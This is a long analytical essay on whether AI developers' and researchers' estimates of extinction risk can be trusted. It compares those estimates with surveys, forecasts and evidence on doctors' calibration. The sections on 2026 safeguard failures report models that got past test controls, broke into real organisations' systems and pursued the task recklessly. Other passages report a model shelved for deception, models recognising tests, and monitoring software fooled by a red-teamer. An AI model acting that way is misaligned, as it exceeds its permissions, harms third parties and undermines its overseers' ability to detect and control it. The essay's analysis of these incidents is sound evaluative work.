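Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 AI researchers are very worried about extinction. If 20% of the worried researchers and 6% of the others reply to a survey, it will get 20 replies from worried researchers and 54 from the rest. The response rate will be 7.4%, and 27% of respondents will be very worried, compared with 10% of all researchers. If researchers who are tired of hearing about extinction are the most likely to reply, the survey will instead understate how many are worried. A low response rate makes either error possible but doesn't prove that one has happened.

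### Familiarity with safety concepts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the source of the disagreement in what experts have read. The survey covered 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about 10% of those emailed. They rated how well they knew several technical terms, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some of the average ratings were:

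| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

People in industry were slightly more likely than academics to think the risks are overstated, but slightly less likely to think that AI can always be turned off. The groups were too small for either difference to mean much. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of 1/7 and those for industry are all multiples of 1/14, so apparently only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry rated the statements.

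The differences between safety researchers and everyone else were much larger. Safety researchers were also the most likely to think that existing methods can produce AGI, so part of the disagreement about danger may be about how capable AI will become.

The least concerned people in the survey knew the least about safety concepts. At least 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being shut down. People who knew the concept better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was wider for scalable oversight, with 15% of those who knew that concept well thinking we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the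 others.

Field suggests that skeptics' views may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. That could be true, but the cause could also run the other way, since researchers who worry about AI have more reason to look up the arguments and learn the vocabulary than those who think the worry is silly. A person's job could also explain both their worry and their familiarity, because safety researchers use these terms at work. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship program, which also funded the study. Seven very worried people who know all the terms could produce much of a correlation of −0.23, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

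The survey included a small experiment in which software randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Participants' views barely changed, whichever one they read. If skeptics were calm only because they didn't know the arguments, the warnings should have worried them. But a few minutes of reading doesn't teach someone a field. Also, only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

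The Harvard event had a clearer effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. However, no comparison group heard a different talk, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, Soares, who coauthored both the book and the study. Before the event, people who already knew the arguments gave much the same estimates as people who didn't, which conflicts with Field's results.

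Even if learning the arguments makes people more worried, that is not a strong reason to defer to those who have learned them, because the arguments are public and outsiders can judge them for themselves. The safety researchers in Field's sample were also slightly less familiar than the others with standard machine-learning concepts. An outsider who wants to defer to experts would therefore have to decide whether that means people who know how the systems work or people who have studied how they might go wrong.

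### What Anthropic's staff expect

Anthropic has surveyed its own employees and compared them with the American public, but the published findings concern what AI will be able to do and how it will affect the economy. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report large differences:

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
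| Think AI could handle 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Say that AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

According to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults took part in August 2026, and the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now but disagreed about how fast it will improve. Part of the gap in the second row probably reflects the kind of work people do, since AI can take over a programmer's job more easily than a plumber's.

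Academic researchers may expect less from AI than Anthropic's staff do. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That survey was earlier and asked a different question, so we can't use it to measure the difference.

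None of this shows how dangerous Anthropic's employees think AI is. Among the 59 safety leaders, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk of catastrophe, though the correlation between expected date and risk was weak (−0.25). In the UCL survey, 5% of researchers who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their chief worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't think it inevitable. But those who thought it inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

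A doctor who overestimates how well a drug works is an optimist, at least about its benefits. An AI developer who overestimates how capable models will become may expect too much danger as well as too much benefit, because the catastrophes people fear most require very capable systems. If Anthropic's staff have overestimated how capable models will be in 2030, their estimates of existential risk may also be too high.

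### The missing survey of frontier staff

No one appears to have published a representative survey of what frontier-company employees think about existential risk. The evidence comes from people who chose to speak. Coxon's comparison of his two employers is one person's impression. According to Fortune (2026), he said that staff at Anthropic understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first".

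Far more people signed the July open letter on pacing AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatures made on 28 July, lists 1,134 employees, of whom 267 signed anonymously. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. These totals don't establish which company's staff are the most worried, because the companies differ in size and colleagues may have encouraged one another to sign. In August, 1,334 Anthropic employees answered the company's survey, so the signatories were probably no more than about 40% of its staff. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, feared for their careers or never got around to signing.

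Earlier attempts to survey specialists had trouble reaching company staff. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* describes a questionnaire sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues. Only 44 replied, and none gave DeepMind as their affiliation. Their median estimates were 20% on one question about existential risk and 30% on another, which again suggests that wording matters a lot.

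A useful survey would take a random sample of employees from each frontier company, including people in sales and engineering as well as safety teams. An outside organization would need to run it and guarantee anonymity, because employees might hesitate to tell their employer that its product could kill everyone, or that its safety team is exaggerating. It would ask separately about extinction and loss of control, with a fixed deadline, and put the same questions to academic AI researchers and the public at the same time. More than a thousand Anthropic employees have already answered a questionnaire about the future of AI. A survey that also recorded seniority could test Marks's claim that the most senior employees are the most concerned.

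## How developers' past forecasts and safety judgments turned out

We can't wait until 2036 to find out whether Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction was sensible, but people who work with AI have made many other predictions, and some can already be checked. Forecasters predicted in 2022 how quickly AI would improve, programmers predicted how much time it would save them, and AI companies judged that their safety tests were safe to run. Someone who was right about these things could still be wrong about extinction, but checking these judgments is the nearest equivalent to comparing a surgeon's predictions with the death rate.

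### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts in a relevant field, such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the median AI expert saw a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance at a little over 2%. For extinction, the median estimate was between 3% and 4% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Both groups barely changed their estimates after months of argument.

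The experts and superforecasters differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The wording of the question may matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in two ways, their typical answer was 5% for one version and 1 in 15 million for the other, a far larger difference than the tenfold gap between experts and superforecasters.

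By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered subjects including bioweapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

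The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved, and the experts 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching it by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025.

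The experts therefore erred in the opposite direction from the investigators who expected too much of their own clinical trials. Four results are weak evidence, though, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. Most of the experts also weren't building frontier models, so we may not be able to generalize from their caution to the people who are.

The institute also found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. The review therefore gives no reason to prefer the experts' risk estimates or the superforecasters'. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and skill at predicting the growth of solar power may not extend to predicting extinction. Still, a forecaster whose low estimate depended on AI improving slowly now has a reason to raise it.

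### Predictions by the heads of AI companies

Heads of AI companies make so many predictions that it would be easy to pick three that make their record look good or bad. The table below lists one prediction each from the heads of three companies. All three men made their predictions in the first three months of 2025, set a deadline within that year and named a result that outsiders could at least roughly check.

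| Who and when | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March | AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months | Miss |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, February | An OpenAI model might be the world's best competitive programmer by the end of the year | Hit, roughly |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, January | Drugs designed with AI would, he hoped, be in clinical trials by the end of the year | Miss |

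In October 2025, Amodei said AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. But that autumn Google, which employs some of the heaviest users of AI coding tools, put its own share at about 50%, and the share across the whole software industry was surely lower. Hassabis was talking about Isomorphic Labs, a drug company he also runs, which had not started a clinical trial by the end of 2025.

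Altman's prediction came true that September at the world finals of the main university programming contest, where an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. But Altman had a different ranking in mind, and he had said "maybe", so he deserves less credit than someone who had given a probability of 80%.

The two wrong predictions depended on things outside the laboratory, such as how fast other companies changed their habits and how long it takes to prepare a drug for testing. The correct one was about puzzles that a computer can mark. This pattern may be real, since investigators also did far worse at predicting when their clinical trials would finish than whether the treatment would work. But three predictions can't establish it, and a different rule for choosing them could have produced three correct ones.

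All three men were predicting progress rather than danger. Amodei had predicted danger in July 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee of a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI could supply the missing pieces for a large biological attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published just over three years later, concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

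Amodei's warning seems to have been broadly right. However, his own company made that assessment, and almost any outcome is consistent with a "substantial risk."

### Programmers who thought AI was saving them time

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has measured how well people judge how much AI helps their own work. In early 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who brought 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs, from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI tools.

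The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

These programmers used AI but didn't develop it. Attachment to their own habits was also not the only possible reason for their error, because the outside specialists METR asked to predict the result, who weren't doing the tasks, were even further off. Economists expected AI to save 39% of the time, and machine-learning experts expected 38%.

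The finding that AI slowed people down soon went out of date. In February 2026, METR reported on a second trial with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but in both groups the true effect could have been anything from a large saving to a 9% slowdown. METR had little faith in these figures because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it, so the trial probably understated how much AI was helping. METR began redesigning the experiment.

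People can use a tool for weeks and still be wrong about whether it helps, as doctors can be wrong about a pill.

No similar trial has tested people who build frontier models, although many of them use AI all day. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji. Their average estimate for October 2026 was that the company's best internal model had made their own work about twelve times as fast. After months of examining the company, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models only about twice as fast as before.

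The two figures measure different things, so the staff could be right. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for a model to train. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems wise given how badly the programmers in its own trial judged their speed.

### Safeguards that failed in 2026

A company that tests a model's ability to break into computers has to judge whether the test is safe. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in such a test had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up.

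Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Staff had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about it until the search, and the two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

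Staff at both companies had relied on a barrier that failed. These were plain errors of optimism.

Anthropic's explanation of its incidents changed over the next six weeks. On July 30, it described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs a model during a test. It argued that the models had been following instructions and had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In a letter to Congress, the company also blamed the faulty setup. Anthropic later retreated from that letter, as *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better.

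At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed a failure of operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic published a much longer analysis that focused on the models and concluded that they had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their task recklessly. The company also regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said".

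Better experiments caused much of this change. In July, Anthropic had relied mainly on the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. For the September analysis, researchers restarted the models partway through the original runs and changed the evidence they were given. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, hardly changed its behavior when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

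The new experiments also undermined one of the more hopeful findings from July. Anthropic had cited its most recent model's decision to stop its attack after identifying the target as real as one reason for "cautious optimism". But when researchers restarted that model at various points, it usually continued the attack. The original result may have been luck, which a single run could not rule out.

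Anthropic's first account was therefore too reassuring, as one would expect from a company judging its own product. The company says its analysis was preliminary because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Haste alone could just as easily have made the account too harsh, but one case isn't enough to tell whether haste or optimism caused the error. Anthropic published the correction itself, and on September 1 it had already raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents.

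Some outsiders still prefer something closer to the first explanation. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents. He has a point, since a closed connection would have prevented all of Anthropic's cases whatever the models were inclined to do. But the tests Anthropic runs to find dangerous behavior before it releases a model still fell short, because by the company's own account they gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

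### The model that OpenAI held back

Companies' tests sometimes lead them to conclusions that cost them money. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the problems included more deception and trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

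If OpenAI's staff always underestimated danger, the company would probably have sold the model. Its decision not to sell deserves more weight than a reassuring statement, because OpenAI gave up revenue by making it.

We still can't tell whether the decision was correct, because the public never used the model and nobody knows what harm it would have done. Similarly, the studies of surgeons' forecasts couldn't show how surgery would have gone for the patients whom surgeons turned away. OpenAI also made its decision about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when it had unusually strong reasons to be careful. It may have been less strict in the spring.

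### What outside reviewers concluded

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so readers can compare the company's judgment with that of an outsider that saw much of the same evidence.

| Anthropic report | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, on AI that automates research | Catastrophic risk is very low | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
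| August 2026, on misaligned models | Catastrophic risk is low | Agreed, but questioned the methods |
| August 2026, on AI that automates research | Catastrophic risk is low | Agreed, but thought the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

In its review of the February report, METR (2026) objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey about how much the company's models could do. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR wrote that the report alone would probably have led it to reject the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

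A reader who deferred to Anthropic's verdict in February would therefore have reached the right conclusion, while one persuaded by the report's reasoning would have reached it by luck.

The dispute over the August report was about speed. Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for when AI dramatically accelerates the development of better AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold when its models are improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the cause.

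In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it wrote that an overall factor above 2 "seems plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

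After studying internal data and interviewing staff, most of the METR team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They estimated that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the doubling, but the estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, such as those in benchmarks, whose answers a computer or person can easily grade.

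METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had plausibly crossed the threshold. In the same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

With this much uncertainty, a factor just under 2 and one just over 2 are practically the same estimate, but the wording differed. Anthropic's researchers had written down their doubts, and the public version presented the more reassuring side of them. That is a reason to correct the risk estimates in a company's public statements upwards, but not necessarily its employees' private ones.

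Another of METR's criticisms looks stronger in hindsight. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or its maker. METR's main disagreement was about how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment was to detect a badly behaved model. Six months later, Anthropic admitted that its assessments had missed the problems behind the cybersecurity incidents.

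Outside reviewers sometimes find that things are no worse than the company thought. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR (2026) concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

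These reviews are less independent than a regulator's audit. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing from that review.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence on research speed that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but the redactions mean that readers who don't want to defer to Anthropic have to defer to METR instead.

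### Why the known failures are a biased sample

Safeguards that hold rarely get written about, so the events of 2026 are not enough to conclude that AI companies are bad at judging whether their safeguards work.

Suppose a company runs 100 dangerous tests in a year, and its staff are 97% sure each time that the barriers will hold. If the staff are calibrated, the barriers will fail in about three tests. Newspapers will report only those three, so a reader who knows only the news will think the staff are always wrong.

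Anthropic reported in July that it had searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found that six of them, or about one in 23,500, involved break-ins. In September it described a search of roughly 481 million records, which found the fourth incident again but no others as serious.

Those figures measure how often models misbehaved, not how often staff misjudged a safeguard. All four incidents took place in tests from the same partner, which had wrongly left the connection open, so they are closer to four results of one mistaken belief than to four separate mistakes. The number of harmless runs doesn't make that belief any less mistaken.

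The list of known failures may also be incomplete. Anthropic began searching only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first search missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of records. Other developers may have had similar failures that they did not look for or did not publish.

To measure how good a company's safety judgments are, outsiders would need a complete list of them, with numerical probabilities, written down before the outcomes were known. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) instead grade various dangers as "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely". If "very unlikely" means 5%, about one in 20 dangers with that grade should turn out to be real, and if it means 0.1%, about one in 1,000 should. A single failure would be unremarkable at 5% but alarming at 0.1%.

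## Does the medical evidence carry over to AI developers?

Readers can use the medical evidence to correct a developer's estimate only if doctors and developers err for similar reasons. The two groups differ in the feedback they get, what they stand to gain, who joins and speaks for them, and the kind of event they are judging.

### Feedback

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how experts' intuitions fail, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions work. They expected to disagree when they compared their findings, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) report that they agreed on most points. In their view, people develop trustworthy intuitions only if the environment is regular enough for available signs to predict what will happen, and if they can learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

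Nurses who care for sick newborns meet both conditions. Some could spot a life-threatening infection before blood tests turned positive, and researchers who questioned them found that the nurses were using real signs, including a few that were not in medical textbooks. A stock trader can practice for just as long without gaining a similar skill, because share prices already reflect any useful public sign. Kahneman and Klein consider medicine fairly regular and long-term political forecasting hopeless, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

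Kahneman and Klein call it fractionated expertise when someone has skill at one task and none at another. This is common in medicine. Surgeons, who hear about deaths within weeks, are good at telling which patients are most likely to die. Doctors never learn which scan caused a cancer, and their estimates of radiation doses were far off.

AI developers' expertise is probably fractionated too, meaning that they are expert in some parts of their work and not in others. They find out quickly whether their code runs and whether a new model beats the old one. They learn more slowly whether their safeguards work. Anthropic, for example, discovered its open internet connection only by searching old records. Developers get no feedback about extinction. A ten-year estimate such as Hubinger's also depends on governments and rival companies, so Kahneman and Klein would presumably class it with political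 forecasts.

Someone with this mixture of skills can easily become overconfident. Kahneman and Klein describe financial and intelligence analysts who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments and become confident in their long-term ones too. An engineer who has correctly predicted the results of dozens of training runs may feel just as sure about the next decade, and outsiders shouldn't treat that feeling as evidence that the long-term forecast is right.

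Feedback can even mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and, because he didn't wash his hands, infected them. AI safety tests may mislead developers in a different way. Coxon told Mills that models' awareness of being tested is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, its developers will get reassuring results whether or not it is safe.

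Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition. A developer who reaches a risk estimate of 10% through an explicit argument could be right without any feedback, but outsiders can examine that argument, so they have less need to defer.

### Incentives

In medicine, money usually pushes opinion towards more treatment. Urologists who bought radiotherapy machines sent more patients for radiotherapy. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on how laypeople should choose between specialists, cites a comparison of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses sponsored by drug companies, 5% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits.

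AI developers have incentives both to overstate and to understate risk. An employee with shares gains when investors believe the technology will be extremely powerful and loses if a government halts its development, and a warning about extinction could have either effect. An engineer's career depends on releasing products, while a safety researcher's depends on employers and funders taking the danger seriously. Strict regulation would cost a large AI company money, though it might hurt smaller competitors more.

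Surgeons face nothing like this, since patients don't choose an operation because the surgeon says it could be fatal. If patients learn that a surgeon earns more by operating, they can guess which way the advice is biased. Readers can't do the same with an AI researcher just by learning that the researcher owns shares. They would at least also need to know what job the researcher does and what effect the researcher expects their words to have.

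### Who joins, stays and speaks

People who expect AI to progress quickly are more likely to make a career of it. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, argues that AI experts will therefore predict human-level AI earlier than randomly chosen people with the same knowledge would. In the predictions the group analyzed, AGI researchers typically expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. The gap may reflect knowledge that the other researchers lack rather than bias. AI Impacts thinks the bias is probably no larger than the gap.

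Later results fit this argument poorly. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated AI progress, although selection should have led them to overestimate it.

*The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an essay on an online forum, extends the argument to other subjects. Selection often has the greatest effect on the opinions of the people who know most about a question. Few people become string theorists unless they already find string theory promising. In a survey of philosophers, 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with 16% of all respondents.

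According to the essay, this would happen even if every expert were perfectly rational. If students with identical values and starting beliefs come across different evidence about AI risk, those who happen to see the alarming evidence will think the subject more worth studying, and more of them will enter the field. The field will then be more worried than the evidence as a whole justifies.

One commenter objected that the effects of early luck shouldn't last, because a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann shows that rational people who start from the same beliefs and know each other to be rational must end up agreeing. The essay's author replied that for that to happen, researchers would have to share every belief faster than they formed new ones. Real experts fall far short of that. In the 2022 tournament, months of argument barely changed anyone's estimates.

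Selection can push AI developers' risk estimates up or down. Some people refuse to join a frontier company because they think the work is too dangerous, while others join its safety team for the same reason. Employees who become alarmed may leave, as Coxon did, which makes the remaining staff calmer on average. But among those who remain, worried employees have more reason to post about extinction than colleagues who don't expect it.

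Medical researchers could largely avoid this last problem because they chose whom to ask, whereas nearly all the evidence about frontier developers' fears comes from people who volunteered it.

An invented example shows how much that could matter. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 2% means odds of 1 to 49. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and adding 1 to them multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose researchers' log-odds of an AI catastrophe follow a bell curve centered on −3.89, which corresponds to a probability of 2%, with a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of the researchers then give a probability between 0.7% and 5.3%.

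In any bell curve, the top tenth average about 1.755 standard deviations above the center. The most worried tenth of these researchers therefore have average log-odds of

−3.89 + 1.755 ≈ −2.14,

which converts back to a probability of about 10.5%. If only they speak in public, outsiders will hear 10.5% from a field whose typical member believes 2%, even though the speakers know nothing that their colleagues don't. If only the least worried tenth spoke, outsiders would hear about 0.35%.

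Real experts disagree more than this. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter at 0.25% or less, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3. Even a standard deviation of 2 would raise the figure for the most worried tenth in the example to 41%.

The example assumes that worry is unrelated to knowledge. If the most worried tenth are worried because of something they have seen, a reader who corrects their 10.5% back to 2% will discard the best evidence available. Marks's remark that senior staff are more concerned suggests that people who know more may worry more, but it is one person's impression.

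### A repeated procedure and an unprecedented event

A surgeon estimating the risk of a bypass can start from the results of thousands of earlier bypasses, and even investigators testing a new drug can start from the share of earlier trials that succeeded. AI developers estimating the risk of extinction from superintelligence have no comparable record, because there are no known cases of anyone building one.

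Some of developers' judgments concern repeated events, such as whether the barriers around a dangerous test will hold or whether monitoring software will catch a misbehaving model. Surgeons' judgments of their own work are a reasonable comparison for these, and a company could keep the same kind of record that hospitals do. A good record on such questions would help support an estimate of extinction risk but wouldn't be enough, because that estimate also depends on systems that don't exist yet.

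### What a stated 10% could mean

A reader who suspects that a developer's risk estimates are consistently too low or too high can correct for it. This is easier with odds than with probabilities, because tripling a probability of 40% would give an impossible 120%. Suppose the developer estimates a risk of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the developer has understated the odds threefold, the corrected odds are 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. If the developer has overstated them threefold, the corrected odds are 1 to 27, or 3.6%.

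To be useful here, the medical evidence would have to show which correction to make to a developer's estimate. The table below applies average errors from the medical studies to a developer's risk estimate of 10%. For clinical trials, the bad outcome is failing to show a benefit or finishing late.

| Who estimated what | Expected | Happened | A stated 10% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons, death after high-risk coronary bypass | 12% | 6.1% | 5% |
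| American surgeons, death after heart surgery | 5.6% | 3.3% | 6% |
| Surgeons, leak from a join in the bowel | 7.8% | 13.6% | 17% |
| Investigators, trial shows no significant benefit | 40.4% | 56.7% | 18% |
| Investigators, trial finishes late | 27.8% | 86.6% | 65% |

The results range from half the stated figure to more than six times that figure. To choose a row, a reader would have to know which medical judgment an extinction estimate most resembles. Extinction is like a patient's death because it is the outcome practitioners would most regret failing to foresee, and surgeons overstate the risk of death. But extinction could also happen because developers' own safeguards failed, and surgeons are too optimistic about their own stitching. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the first would lower the estimate and the second would raise it, so a reader can't tell from the medical evidence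 which way to correct the estimate or by how much.

### Deferring because insiders see unreleased models

Some people would defer to developers anyway. VandeHei and Allen argue that it is reckless to dismiss people who work with powerful models before the public can. On this view, an outsider who puts the risk at 1% is like a patient arguing with a surgeon about an operation that only the surgeon has performed.

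Kahneman and Klein's work gives this answer some support. Skilled people often can't describe the signs they rely on, and the neonatal nurses couldn't at first. A researcher who has watched hundreds of models misbehave might correctly sense that something is wrong before they can explain it. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent insiders from giving their best reasons.

But the nurses had seen many infected babies and soon learned whether their judgments were right. Early access to a model mainly helps an insider judge what that model can do, how it behaves and how good the next one is likely to be. It helps much less in judging whether an untried alignment method will work on a superintelligence. An outsider therefore has good reason to defer to an insider who reports that unreleased models deceive their supervisors more often than last year's did, but much less reason to defer to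 that insider's 10% risk estimate.

Access to unreleased models also can't justify deferring only to alarming statements. The people who write companies' reassuring risk reports have that access too, so a reader who defers to Hubinger because of what he has seen should also give weight to those reports.

### Discounting the warnings as advertising

Others think the warnings serve the companies. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that talk of extinction can also advertise the technology's power. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) interprets insiders' warnings as a claim that their work matters more than anything else and deserves investment to match. It adds that the fantasy of extinction distracts from damage AI is already doing. According to Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the most popular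 version of this view is that if AI is that dangerous, governments may allow only a few large, well-connected companies to build it.

Coxon's resignation is a useful test of the sales theory, that employees exaggerate the danger to raise their company's value, because he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. He told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably kept their shares, so Coxon's case is a better test than theirs.

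Coxon's case is still an imperfect test of the sales theory. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which could rise if his posts made investors more excited about AI in general, and he may have gained in other ways, such as from public attention. But he also accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and his shares would lose value if governments responded by restricting it. Although the theory explains his behavior badly, we can learn little from one junior researcher's motives about those of executives who still own large stakes.

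Alexander's three broader objections to the theory are that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be very stupid. To support the first, he cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median in the 2023 survey was 5%.

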